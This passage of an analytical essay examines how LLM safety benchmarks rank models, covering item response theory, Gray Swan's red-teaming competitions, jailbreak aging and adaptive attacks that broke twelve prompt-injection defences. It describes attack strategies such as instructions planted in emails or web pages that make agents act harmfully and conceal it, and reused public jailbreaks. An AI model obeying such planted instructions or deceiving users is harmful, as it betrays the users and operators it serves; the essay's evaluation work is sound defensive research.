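The fit can go wrong because there are so few models. School tests often have thousands of pupils, while a safety benchmark may have more prompts than models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, fitted each half separately and took the 25 prompts with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these prompts kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding prior assumptions that pull back extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*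 (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions. The methods that can handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and prompt estimates when there were few models or the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Spagliardi and colleagues used variational inference, one of the four methods tested, so their estimates for the benchmarks with only 29 models deserve particular caution.

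Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested whether one dimension is enough. They ran up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark. One factor explained 47% of the variation in these estimates, two explained 69%, and three 77%. They are confident that there are at least two dimensions but less sure about a third.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. But both correlated negatively, at about −0.7, with OR-Bench-Hard, which penalizes models for refusing harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses everything would rank at the top of the first two benchmarks and at the bottom of the third. So even if θ and raw score rank models almost identically within HarmBench, the same models could rank very differently on another benchmark.

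The researchers named their three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The contextual harm factor is based on AdvBench and a set of health questions, the only two benchmarks they scored by string matching, so it may partly reflect the scoring method. That would also help explain why AdvBench and HarmBench fell into different groups, although both consist of harmful requests.

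### A model trained against one kind of attack

The third requirement fails when a developer trains a model against one family of attacks. In the earlier example, model A resisted the old attacks better than model B but resisted the new ones less well.

No values of θ can produce this pattern, because when a is positive, the formula gives the model with the higher θ a better chance on every prompt. If researchers fitted the formula anyway with the same a for every prompt, θ would rank the models by their raw scores, so the ranking would still depend on the mix of attacks.

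One-dimensional IRT therefore assumes that changing the weights could not reverse a ranking, except by chance, when that is what we want to find out. A single θ per model also can't explain why so many pairs of models changed order between the two placements in Sakib and colleagues' prompt-injection tests.

A two-dimensional version, which Stanford AIMS Lab describes for ordinary ability and resistance to attacks, could instead give each model one θ for old attacks and another for new ones. It would fit A and B perfectly, but deciding which model is safer overall would again require choosing a weight for each θ.

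Attacks that disguise a request in a code or a rare language don't fit the formula for another reason. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that researchers have repeatedly found that weaker models can't read such prompts, while more capable models can and may comply. This is probably why Vicuna looked safe on requests in Zulu. If the more capable models are also safer on most other prompts, such a prompt needs a negative *a*, which the fitting procedure used by Spagliardi and colleagues doesn't allow.

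### Detecting prompts that treat models differently

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities, have a standard check for this problem. The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* defines differential item functioning (DIF) as a difference in the chances of getting a given score on an item between people from different groups who have the same underlying ability. Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning* describes one way to test for it: fit the model once with the same item parameters for both groups and again with separate ones. If the second fit is significantly better, the item has DIF.

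For jailbreaks, testers could estimate θ from other prompts, then compare models trained against role-play attacks with models that were not. Suppose that among models with θ = 1, the trained ones resist a role-play prompt 90% of the time and the others 60%. With a = 1, the prompt's difficulty b is −1.2 for the trained models and 0.6 for the others, so no single value of b describes the prompt for both groups.

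The test needs enough models in each group, and outsiders may not know what a developer trained on. The result also depends on the prompts used for matching. If most of those were role-play attacks, the trained models would get a high θ, and the other attacks would look unusual instead.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) grouped models by family, such as Llama or Qwen, on five tests of knowledge and reasoning. They kept the half of the questions with the least differential item functioning (DIF), preserved the mix of subjects and difficulty, and rescored models they had not used to choose the questions. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the five tests, 31% to 47% of pairs changed order when the two models came from different families and had scored within one percentage point of each other. Random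 halves with the same mix reversed only 11% to 25% of these pairs on the same four tests. No family benefited consistently from the change in questions.

DIF can be even more common between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated questions with the English versions and found significant DIF in an average of 48% of questions on a mathematics test and 32% on a general knowledge test. A difficulty estimate for an English prompt may therefore be badly wrong for its translation.

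Removing every prompt with DIF would be a mistake. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) studied 42,180 school-test questions and found that many of the words associated with DIF reflected minor topics the test was meant to cover. Similarly, a role-play prompt with DIF may be good evidence that some developers have fixed that weakness and others have not. The DIF could also arise because the judge misreads one model family's answers, so someone has to read the responses to determine the cause.

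Related measures called person-fit statistics identify unusual models instead of unusual prompts, by flagging a test-taker who fails easy items but passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious on HarmBench, but only in their weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. Person-fit flagged 90% of the category-specific runs and 97% of the trigger-phrase runs, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. When models were cautious on every prompt, it flagged only 35%, because their results resembled those of ordinary models with a higher θ. A model trained against one family of attacks might show the same kind of uneven pattern, although the researchers did not test this.

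### Fitting the formula to jailbreaks

Most of this evidence comes from direct requests. A Stanford AIMS Lab textbook writes the 2PL for attacks, with b as the strength of the attack and θ as the model's robustness, but illustrates it with simulated data. Its last chapter, *Conclusion*, suggests a student project to find out whether robustness to attacks is one dimension or several.

The closest real test is the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, one of the eight that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, which measures whether models stay safe when the style of a request changes. This benchmark fell into the same group as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. That suggests models that resist stylistic disguises also tend to refuse plain requests, but it is weak evidence about attacks optimized against a particular model. Biroli fit difficulty to real repeated attacks, but separately for each model, so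 the results don't put prompts on a scale shared by all the models.

Jailbreak scales are also hard to keep fixed over time, because developers train new models on known attacks and the difficulty estimates go out of date. Suppose testers use 50 public attacks as anchors to compare this year's models with next year's. If next year's models have trained on those attacks, they will do very well on the anchors and get a high θ. When they then fail on new attacks, those prompts will get misleadingly high difficulty estimates. Exam boards would face the same problem if their anchor questions leaked, which is one reason to keep them secret.

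## Gray Swan's test set: attacks collected from earlier successes

Gray Swan, the security firm that tested Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, keeps its test items secret so that developers can't prepare their models for them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. The company gets its attacks from the Arena, a series of public competitions in which people try to break anonymous AI models for prize money. Since September 2024, it has run 19 competitions, tested 147 models in them and paid out more than $1 million.

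A test set of attacks that have already worked is demanding, but it can also be biased. If an attack was included because it worked on one model, that model may look weaker than a model nobody had attacked.

Two of the tracker's benchmarks measure how often jailbreaks get models to help with chemical or biological weapons. Each covers 54 models and gives the "chance of a break within one attempt", which is a one-shot ASR. Some attacks are single messages and others are conversations, where an attempt presumably means the whole conversation. The table shows the three newest models with results on both benchmarks.

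| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but some gaps between them are small. If attempts were independent, testers would need about 1,700 attempts per model to show that Astra's chemical attack success rate is lower than Sol's, but only about 140 to show that it is lower than Neon's. Astra's one-shot chemical rate is consistent with a success rate anywhere from 1.4% to 76% for an attacker who gets 100 independent attempts per goal.

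### The competitions and what they counted

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Participants attacked 22 models, which acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk, and the participant had to obtain another patient's records. Automated judges ruled on each submission, and participants could appeal to government experts.

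Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper reports a higher average ASR, 12.7%, probably because it divides successes by user sessions, and one session can include several attempts. Instructions planted in data that the agent reads succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct chat, so a model's overall rate also depended on how often attackers used each method.

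In its November 2026 competition, Gray Swan counted every user message as an attempt. Someone who succeeds with the tenth message of a conversation therefore adds one success and ten attempts. Of 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates can't be compared with the 12.7% from 2025.

Competition rules can affect the scores too. The 2025 prizes depended partly on the total number of breaks, which gave participants a reason to keep using an attack that worked on a weak model. OpenAI's o3 was added late, when participants had already had time to find good attacks, and the paper warns that this may have inflated its attack success rate.

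Gray Swan used the results to build its Agent Red Teaming benchmark. A stricter automated judge screened the successful attacks, and the team then chose up to five for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in all. This cap allowed at most 220 attacks per model and 4,840 in total, so close to 220 must have come from most models, and attacks on easily broken models could not dominate the set.

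The team ran these attacks on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten, most models did so in nearly all of them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition.

Attacks that worked on the more robust models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were the most likely to work on other models. Models from the same company also tended to share weaknesses. One template, which needed only a new harmful task each time, succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

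### Why selection favors models that nobody attacked

Suppose a firm has 1,000 attacks. Model G breaks on a random 100 of them and model H on a separately drawn random 100, so the two are equally robust. The firm keeps only the attacks that broke G. If each model always responds to a given attack in the same way, G scores 100% on the new set. H scores about 10%, because about ten of the 100 attacks that broke G also break H.

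Keeping the attacks that broke either model would make the comparison between G and H fair again. The set would have about 190 attacks, and each model would score about 53%. But a third, equally robust model that wasn't used to select the attacks would score about 10%, so it would look five times as safe as the other two.

The bias is smaller for real models because they share some weaknesses and don't always respond to the same attack in the same way. In every row of this table, the original 1,000 attacks have a 10% success rate against each model, and the firm keeps the attacks that worked on G in a single trial.

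| How the attacks work | G on retest | H on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Each model always breaks on its own random 10% of attacks | 100% | 10% |
| The same, but half of the attacks that break G also break H | 100% | 50% |
| Each model breaks half the time on its own random 20% of attacks | 50% | 10% |
| The same, but half of G's 20% are also in H's 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Every attack works 10% of the time on each model | 10% | 10% |

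In the last row, selection does nothing, because the attacks that worked on G were merely lucky. In general, if p is an attack's chance of working on G and q is its chance of working on H, the expected retest rates are:

G: average of p² ÷ average of p

H: average of pq ÷ average of p

The averages here cover all the original attacks. An attack with a 50% chance of working on G is five times as likely to enter the set as one with a 10% chance, so keeping only the successes weights each attack by p, its chance of working on G. This cannot lower G's expected rate. H's rate rises if attacks that are more likely to work on G are also more likely to work on H, and falls if they are less likely to.

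### Rerunning 2,679 successful attacks

This effect was large in a later Gray Swan competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 models. Participants planted instructions in emails, code or web pages that an agent would read. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually also keep it from telling the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times.

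The researchers then took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran them on all 13 models and two others.

| Model | Rate in the competition | Rate on past successes | Attacks that came from this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 44 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% | 211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% | 344 |
| Nova 1 Premier | Below 8.5% | 51% | 315 |
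| Qwen3 VL 235B | Below 8.5% | 53% | 276 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 16% | 0 |
| Kimi K2 without thinking | Not tested | 35% | 0 |

Selecting attacks that had succeeded before made every rate that can be compared in the table at least five times as high. The broad order remained the same, with Claude models the most robust, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer last. The mix of scenarios may partly explain Gemini's change in rank. Gemini was especially weak when operating a computer, where attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time in the competition, but only about 9% of the 2,679 attacks in the test set were of that kind.

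Opus's attack success rate depended heavily on which model the attacks had earlier worked on. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, while at least half of the 44 that had worked on Opus did so again. Those 44 make up 1.6% of the set but account for at least a third of Opus's failures. Without them, its rate would fall from 2.5% to 1.7% or less.

On the same 44 attacks, the other models' rates ranged from 44% to 81%. At least one model therefore did better than Opus on attacks chosen because they had succeeded against Opus, as we would expect from the example of G and H. The difference could be as small as three attacks, so it may be due to chance. Most of the other models did badly on these attacks, which suggests that attacks strong enough to succeed against Opus exploit weaknesses many models share.

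Selection can't explain most of Gemini 3 Pro's advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 attacks collected from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked on it again, its rate on the remaining attacks would be about 37%, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the full set. Kimi K2 without thinking did worse than the thinking version, although none of the attacks were collected from successes against it. With 13 source models, the direct bias against any one of them is usually modest, but it can matter a lot for a model with few failures.

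The set also reflects the habits of a small group of people. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues identified five templates that worked across several models and scenarios, and in four of them every attack came from a single person. A different group of experts might have found other weaknesses and produced a different ranking.

### When a falling success rate means less than it seems

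Attacks also become less effective with age, because once an attack is public, developers can block its text or train their next model to refuse it. Suppose a developer's old model fails on 30% of a fixed set of attacks and its new model fails on 5%. To check whether the improvement extends beyond that set, testers could write fresh attacks of the same kinds, on which the old model also fails 30% of the time. If the new model fails on 6% of these, the improvement carries over, but if it fails on 28%, the developer has mostly taught it to recognize the old attacks.

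Anthropic Red Team, the set on which 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, is an old test made up of prompts from conversations in which people attacked Anthropic's own models. Testers now give the same prompts to every model. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a catalog page from Stanford, lists 995 prompts and 81 models and marks the benchmark as saturated. Because the prompts are public, the high scores could reflect either general robustness or training on these or similar prompts.

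Claude Opus 4.5's results on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark have the same ambiguity. Its attack success rate of 33.6% at ten attempts was far below the nearly 100% that most models had reached in 2025. If the benchmark had not changed, this was a large improvement against attacks that were several months old. Anthropic might have achieved it by training the model against prompt injection in general or by training it on very similar attacks.

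Results on new attacks are some evidence that the improvement was real. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, people wrote new attacks and could revise them after seeing how the models responded. Attacks still succeeded least often against Opus 4.5, and attackers broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic could not have trained the model on those exact attacks, but it could have trained it on the same general techniques.

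Attack techniques seem to keep working longer than individual attack texts. The 2025 paper lists text that imitates a model's own reasoning among the most common successful strategies. In the later competition, this strategy had the highest success rate of those the researchers ranked, at 4.3%. A developer can therefore block every attack in an old test set without fixing the underlying weakness.

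Some developers don't even block the old texts. In May 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that the model refused every direct request for help with terrorism, cyberattacks, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But it complied with every request when the researchers used, unchanged, a jailbreak that someone had made for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media.

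This result shows that an old attack can still reveal a serious weakness, so it would be a mistake to discard attacks because of their age. It doesn't show how many old attacks still work, because the researchers report on one public jailbreak. That jailbreak worked on 100% of requests, but most other public jailbreaks could have failed. Two other attacks each worked 99.6% of the time, though, so the weakness was not limited to one text.

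Struppek and colleagues point out that DeepSeek can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A known attack's success rate on those copies won't fall over time. A company that serves a closed model can add a filter against the attack the next day, so results for its model should be reported with a date as well as the model's name.

### Fresh attacks and private tests

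Gray Swan responds to the aging of its attacks by running new competitions. It held its indirect prompt-injection competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched the Arena for AI agents in October, with $300,000 in prizes.

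New attacks keep a test relevant but make it harder to follow progress over time. The tracker has a version 2.0 of its prompt-injection benchmark. If a new model scores 5% on version 2.0 and an older one scored 10% on version 1.0, the gap could come from the models or from the attacks. Testers can find out by running the older model on the new version. They could also keep some secret attacks in both versions and compare the models on those.

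The benchmark's attacks are hard to keep secret because Gray Swan gives AI companies that take part in its prompt-injection competition the attacks that worked on their own models and on open-weight ones, so that they can improve their defenses. By the counts in Dziemian and colleagues' paper, Anthropic would have received about 48% of the benchmark's 2,679 attacks and OpenAI about 46%. A company that didn't take part would have only the 95 attacks that Gray Swan published.

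Sharing the attacks is a sensible way to make models safer, but a later Claude or GPT model might then do well on a retest because its developer had trained it on almost half of the test. The best check would be to report results separately for the shared and unshared attacks. The unshared attacks would still be an imperfect control, since attacks on different models often use the same template.

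When testers run a private test on a closed model through the company's own service, they send the prompts to that company's servers. Unless the company agrees not to keep the prompts or train on them, the test may not stay private for long.

Outsiders also can't check private items for harmless requests, near-duplicates or judge errors. Chouldechova and colleagues found the harmless requests in the 160-prompt study by reading the prompts, which they couldn't have done if Chu and colleagues had kept them secret. An independent reviewer with access to the items could check for these problems without making the items public.

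Another option is to publish part of a test and keep the rest private, as Scale AI does with FORTRESS, a set of tests about national security and public safety. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) introduced 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, each with its own rubric for judging the answers. Each is also paired with a harmless prompt to detect models that refuse too much. If the public and private prompts are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public ones has probably trained on them.

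### Artificial Analysis's Safety Index

A newer ranking, the Safety Index, also includes a version of FORTRESS. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced the index in *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026), with 56 models. The index combines four public tests with the company's own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out topics such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. This should avoid many of the borderline requests that distorted the 160-prompt study.

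The Safety Index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. It is therefore not an attack success rate. If it is an ordinary weighted average, which of two models ranks higher can depend on the weights.

| | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Score with two thirds of the weight on refusals | Score with 90% of the weight on refusals |
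|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 99% | 80% | 92.7 | 97.1 |
| Model Q | 95% | 98% | 96.0 | 95.3 |

P would score better on a test that counts only harmful answers, such as Gray Swan's chemical and biological benchmarks. Q would rank first on an index that gave refusals less than about 82% of the weight. Such conflicts are likely in practice. One of the index's components is a version of OR-Bench, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that scored high on HarmBench tended to score low on the hard version of OR-Bench.

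A model that ranks high on Gray Swan's tracker and low on the Safety Index may refuse too many harmless requests, which is a fault in a product but not a weakness against jailbreaks. Comparing the two on robustness would require setting Gray Swan's rates against the refusal rates in AA-Safety-Adversarial, preferably for the same kinds of harm. A model that resisted Artificial Analysis's common techniques but not Gray Swan's competition attacks might have learned to recognize the better-known jailbreaks. The competition attacks could also be stronger, so the evidence for this explanation would be useful only if the model's rank fell much further than other models' ranks from the first test to the second.

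The two rankings may also cover different systems under the same model name. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, where extra safety filters may block a request before the model answers. It runs open-weight models itself, without such filters, because a motivated attacker could do the same. In the competition with 13 models, Gray Swan asked companies to turn off the filters. A closed model with a weak refusal policy but a good filter could therefore do well in Artificial Analysis's tests and badly in Gray Swan's competition.

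Agreement between the rankings would make it less likely that a model's position depended on one team's choice of attacks. But it would be weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated tests, because both cover chemical and biological weapons and Gray Swan is one of the partners that supported the risk taxonomy published with the index. Developers can also train against the same well-known techniques before either company tests their models, which would improve the models' positions in both rankings without protecting them from an attack neither company had collected.

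## Twelve defences retested by attackers who adapt

The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmarks are static, meaning that testers finalise them before seeing any response from the model under test. An adaptive attack changes based on the target's responses or the design of its defence. Real attackers can adapt, so a score on static attacks is useful only if it helps predict how well those attackers would do.

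Suppose a developer builds a filter that blocks the exact text of 1,000 known attacks. The attack success rate on those attacks is 0%, but an attacker who changes a word in each succeeds as often as before.

More generally, let C be the attacks in a corpus and A all the attacks that someone could write, including those in C. For any set of goals:

share broken by at least one attack in C ≤ share broken by at least one attack in A

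The success rate of a fixed set of attacks is therefore only a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve. Even if that rate is 0%, an adaptive attacker's could be anywhere up to 100%.

### Ten, seven and thirteen broken defences

Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem first. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods of detecting such images, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven hid the signal an attacker uses to choose which pixels to change, without making the classifier much harder to fool. Tailored attacks got past all seven, at least in part.

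The resulting paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the defenders then change the defence, the attacker may build a new attack.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences. Adaptive testing was by then the accepted standard, and the people who proposed these defences had tried it themselves, but their tests were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

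### What happened to the twelve

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers working on language models had forgotten this lesson. They had tested most new defences against either a list of old jailbreaks or a general-purpose attack with a small budget. The paper's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

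| Type of defence | Example of an earlier or static result | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | As low as 1% for the first two | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| Separate filter model (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | 0% for PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, 90% to 94% for the others |
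| Hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Almost no missed attacks for Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON when the attacker knew its design |

The test of Data Sentinel measured how well an attacker could switch the model to a different task, so its result isn't comparable with the other defences' success rates. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

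The researchers used four kinds of attack. One follows the model's internal gradients, one trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, one has a language model keep rewriting its most promising attempts, and one relies on people. The reinforcement-learning attack ran 32 sessions of five rounds for each goal, or 160 tries. The rewriting search could make up to 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Its median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence.

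With budgets like these, some of the increase could come from the number of tries alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separated the effect of more tries from the effect of learning from failure in a small experiment. An attacker model got 15 attempts at each of three tasks, either with or without access to its earlier attempts and the target's replies. It succeeded in 13 of 36 runs with this history and in none of 36 without it, so learning from failure made a large difference, at least on these tasks.

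The retest doesn't show that every defence would fail. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan their actions before reading untrusted material, because planted instructions can't change the plan in most of the test scenarios. Such systems are also useful for fewer tasks. An attack may need very little tailoring. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how another team reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers by making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation.

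### People against automated search

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in the human part of the study, and they beat every challenge. The competitors and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of these, while the search succeeded on 69%.

This comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counts as broken if anyone succeeded, and the search ran only once per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. The result is good evidence that a large group of people can find attacks that automated search misses, but not that a typical expert beats the search.

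The success rate per submission was a poor measure of whether a defence helped. On one task, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, and 23.8% succeeded when PromptGuard protected it. PromptGuard, a filter, is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. Participants may have reused what worked on the unprotected version, or more skilled people may have tried the protected one.

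### Do the defences keep their order?

If adaptive attacks raised every attack success rate without changing the defences' ranking, a fixed corpus of attacks would still be good enough for choosing between defences. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing their figures across defences, since the benchmarks differed. But they tested seven of the defences on the same 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, so those seven can be compared. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested an overlapping group of seven defences on AgentDojo, using a much smaller model.

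| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | Qwen3-4B, average of five fixed attacks | Qwen3-4B, average of six adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 3.3% | 33.8% |
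| MELON | 0% | 89% | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Data Sentinel | Not tested | Not tested | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| MetaSecAlign | Not tested | Not tested | 3.5% | 12.5% |

On Gemini, the defences ranked in mostly the same order under adaptive search as on the fixed attack. Three of the 21 pairs of defences changed places, and the defences in each of those pairs were within five points of each other under adaptive search. But a good rank meant less protection under search. A defence that cut the attack success rate from 30% to 15% on the fixed attack cut it only from 100% to 90% under search.

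On Qwen, eight of the 21 pairs changed order, and six of those involved PIGuard. PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate against fixed attacks and the highest against adaptive ones. Its adaptive rate was even slightly higher than with no defence, though the difference was four runs out of 240 and may be due to chance. PIGuard also came last under adaptive attack on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. When defences are ranked by the most successful attack instead of the average, PIGuard fell less on Qwen, from second place to joint fourth.

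Both studies therefore rank PIGuard among the best defences against fixed attacks, but they rank it completely differently against adaptive ones. They used different models, budgets and test cases, so this disagreement is hard to explain. PIGuard may have succeeded with Gemini partly by disrupting the agent's work. Gemini completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard, and an agent that can't finish its tasks may also carry out fewer planted instructions.

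The comparison by He and colleagues has other weaknesses. They ran fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose because the undefended model had already failed on them. They were also promoting their own defence, which had the lowest average attack success rate against both kinds of attack.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training models to resist attacks, BCT and ACT, and shows a clearer reversal. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT on static tests. But when the researchers trained a separate attacker against each version of the model, the attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

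### Do the models keep their order?

Three studies give success rates for several models under both fixed and adaptive attacks. The table shows Nasr and colleagues' results without an added defence. *False Floors* (2026) adapted its attack only mildly, by picking a prompt template for each model instead of using one template throughout. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared fixed disguises, such as ciphers, with a search that refines its prompts in response to the model's answers.

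| Study | Model | Static attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
| | MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |
| *False Floors* | GPT-5.4 | 50.4% | 62.9% |
| | GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.9% | 95.7% |
| | GPT-4o | 59.5% | 57.0% |
| Franco | Claude Fable 5 | 0.04% | 5.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17% | 8.5% |

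In the first and third studies no pair of models changed places, although the search broke Gemini and Llama equally often. In *False Floors*, GPT-4o went from the highest rate of the three to the lowest. The fixed template happened to suit GPT-4o about as well as anything else in the list, while GPT-5.4 Mini had a serious weakness to a different one. (The study had five models, and the attacker kept the fixed template for the other two.)

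Franco also ran the same search against a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1. The attack success rate was 8.75%, higher than for Fable 5, but Franco had switched to a newer attacker model between the two tests, which could account for some of the difference. Franco did not test Fable 5.1 against the static attacks.

*aiXamine* (2026) makes the largest comparison, covering 13 models. It gives robustness scores out of 100, where higher is better, for a fixed set of jailbreaks and for the adaptive attack PAIR.

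| Model | Fixed set | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.1 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4 | 96.8 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 5 |

Only seven of the 78 pairs among the 13 models changed order between the two tests, and most of those had nearly equal scores on both. But Grok 4.1 and GPT-5, which were 0.3 points apart on the fixed set, were 37 points apart in the opposite direction under PAIR. Many of the models scored close to 100 on the fixed set, so only the adaptive attack showed the differences between them.

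These results suggest that adaptive attacks rarely turn the safest model in a group into the least safe one. They often separate models that tie on a fixed corpus, and sometimes they reverse the order of models that were moderately far apart. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on changing the judge or the prompts. Most of the studies cover two to four models, hardly any repeated the whole search to measure chance variation, and all of them changed the number of attempts along with the type of attack.

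The quality of the attacks may matter as much as whether they adapt. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) ranked 34 models using 210 attacks that people had written for particular applications. A language model then rewrote the attacks for other applications and back again, which weakened them. The ranking from the weakened attacks had a correlation of 0.57 with the original, where 1 would mean no change.

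Even when attacks adapt, testers still have to choose the attackers' goals. Jain and colleagues tested three models, each against attackers that got up to 15 rounds. When the goal was to extract another user's password, attackers succeeded half the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the goal was to get a paper accepted by faking authority, they succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and 43% of the time against Gemini. In a test combining these two tasks, Opus would look safer if the password task had less than about 49% of the weight, and Gemini would if it had more.

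### Three objections to adaptive tests

An adaptive attack's success rate depends on the attacker's skill and budget. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that more capable models are generally better attackers against the same target. A low rate may only reflect a weak attacker. In He and colleagues' study, one adaptive attack succeeded against the undefended Qwen model 17.5% of the time, while the best fixed template succeeded 46.2% of the time. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reran 30 attacks on ten models. Against GPT-5.1, a well-known adaptive search never succeeded, while another attack succeeded 94% of the time.

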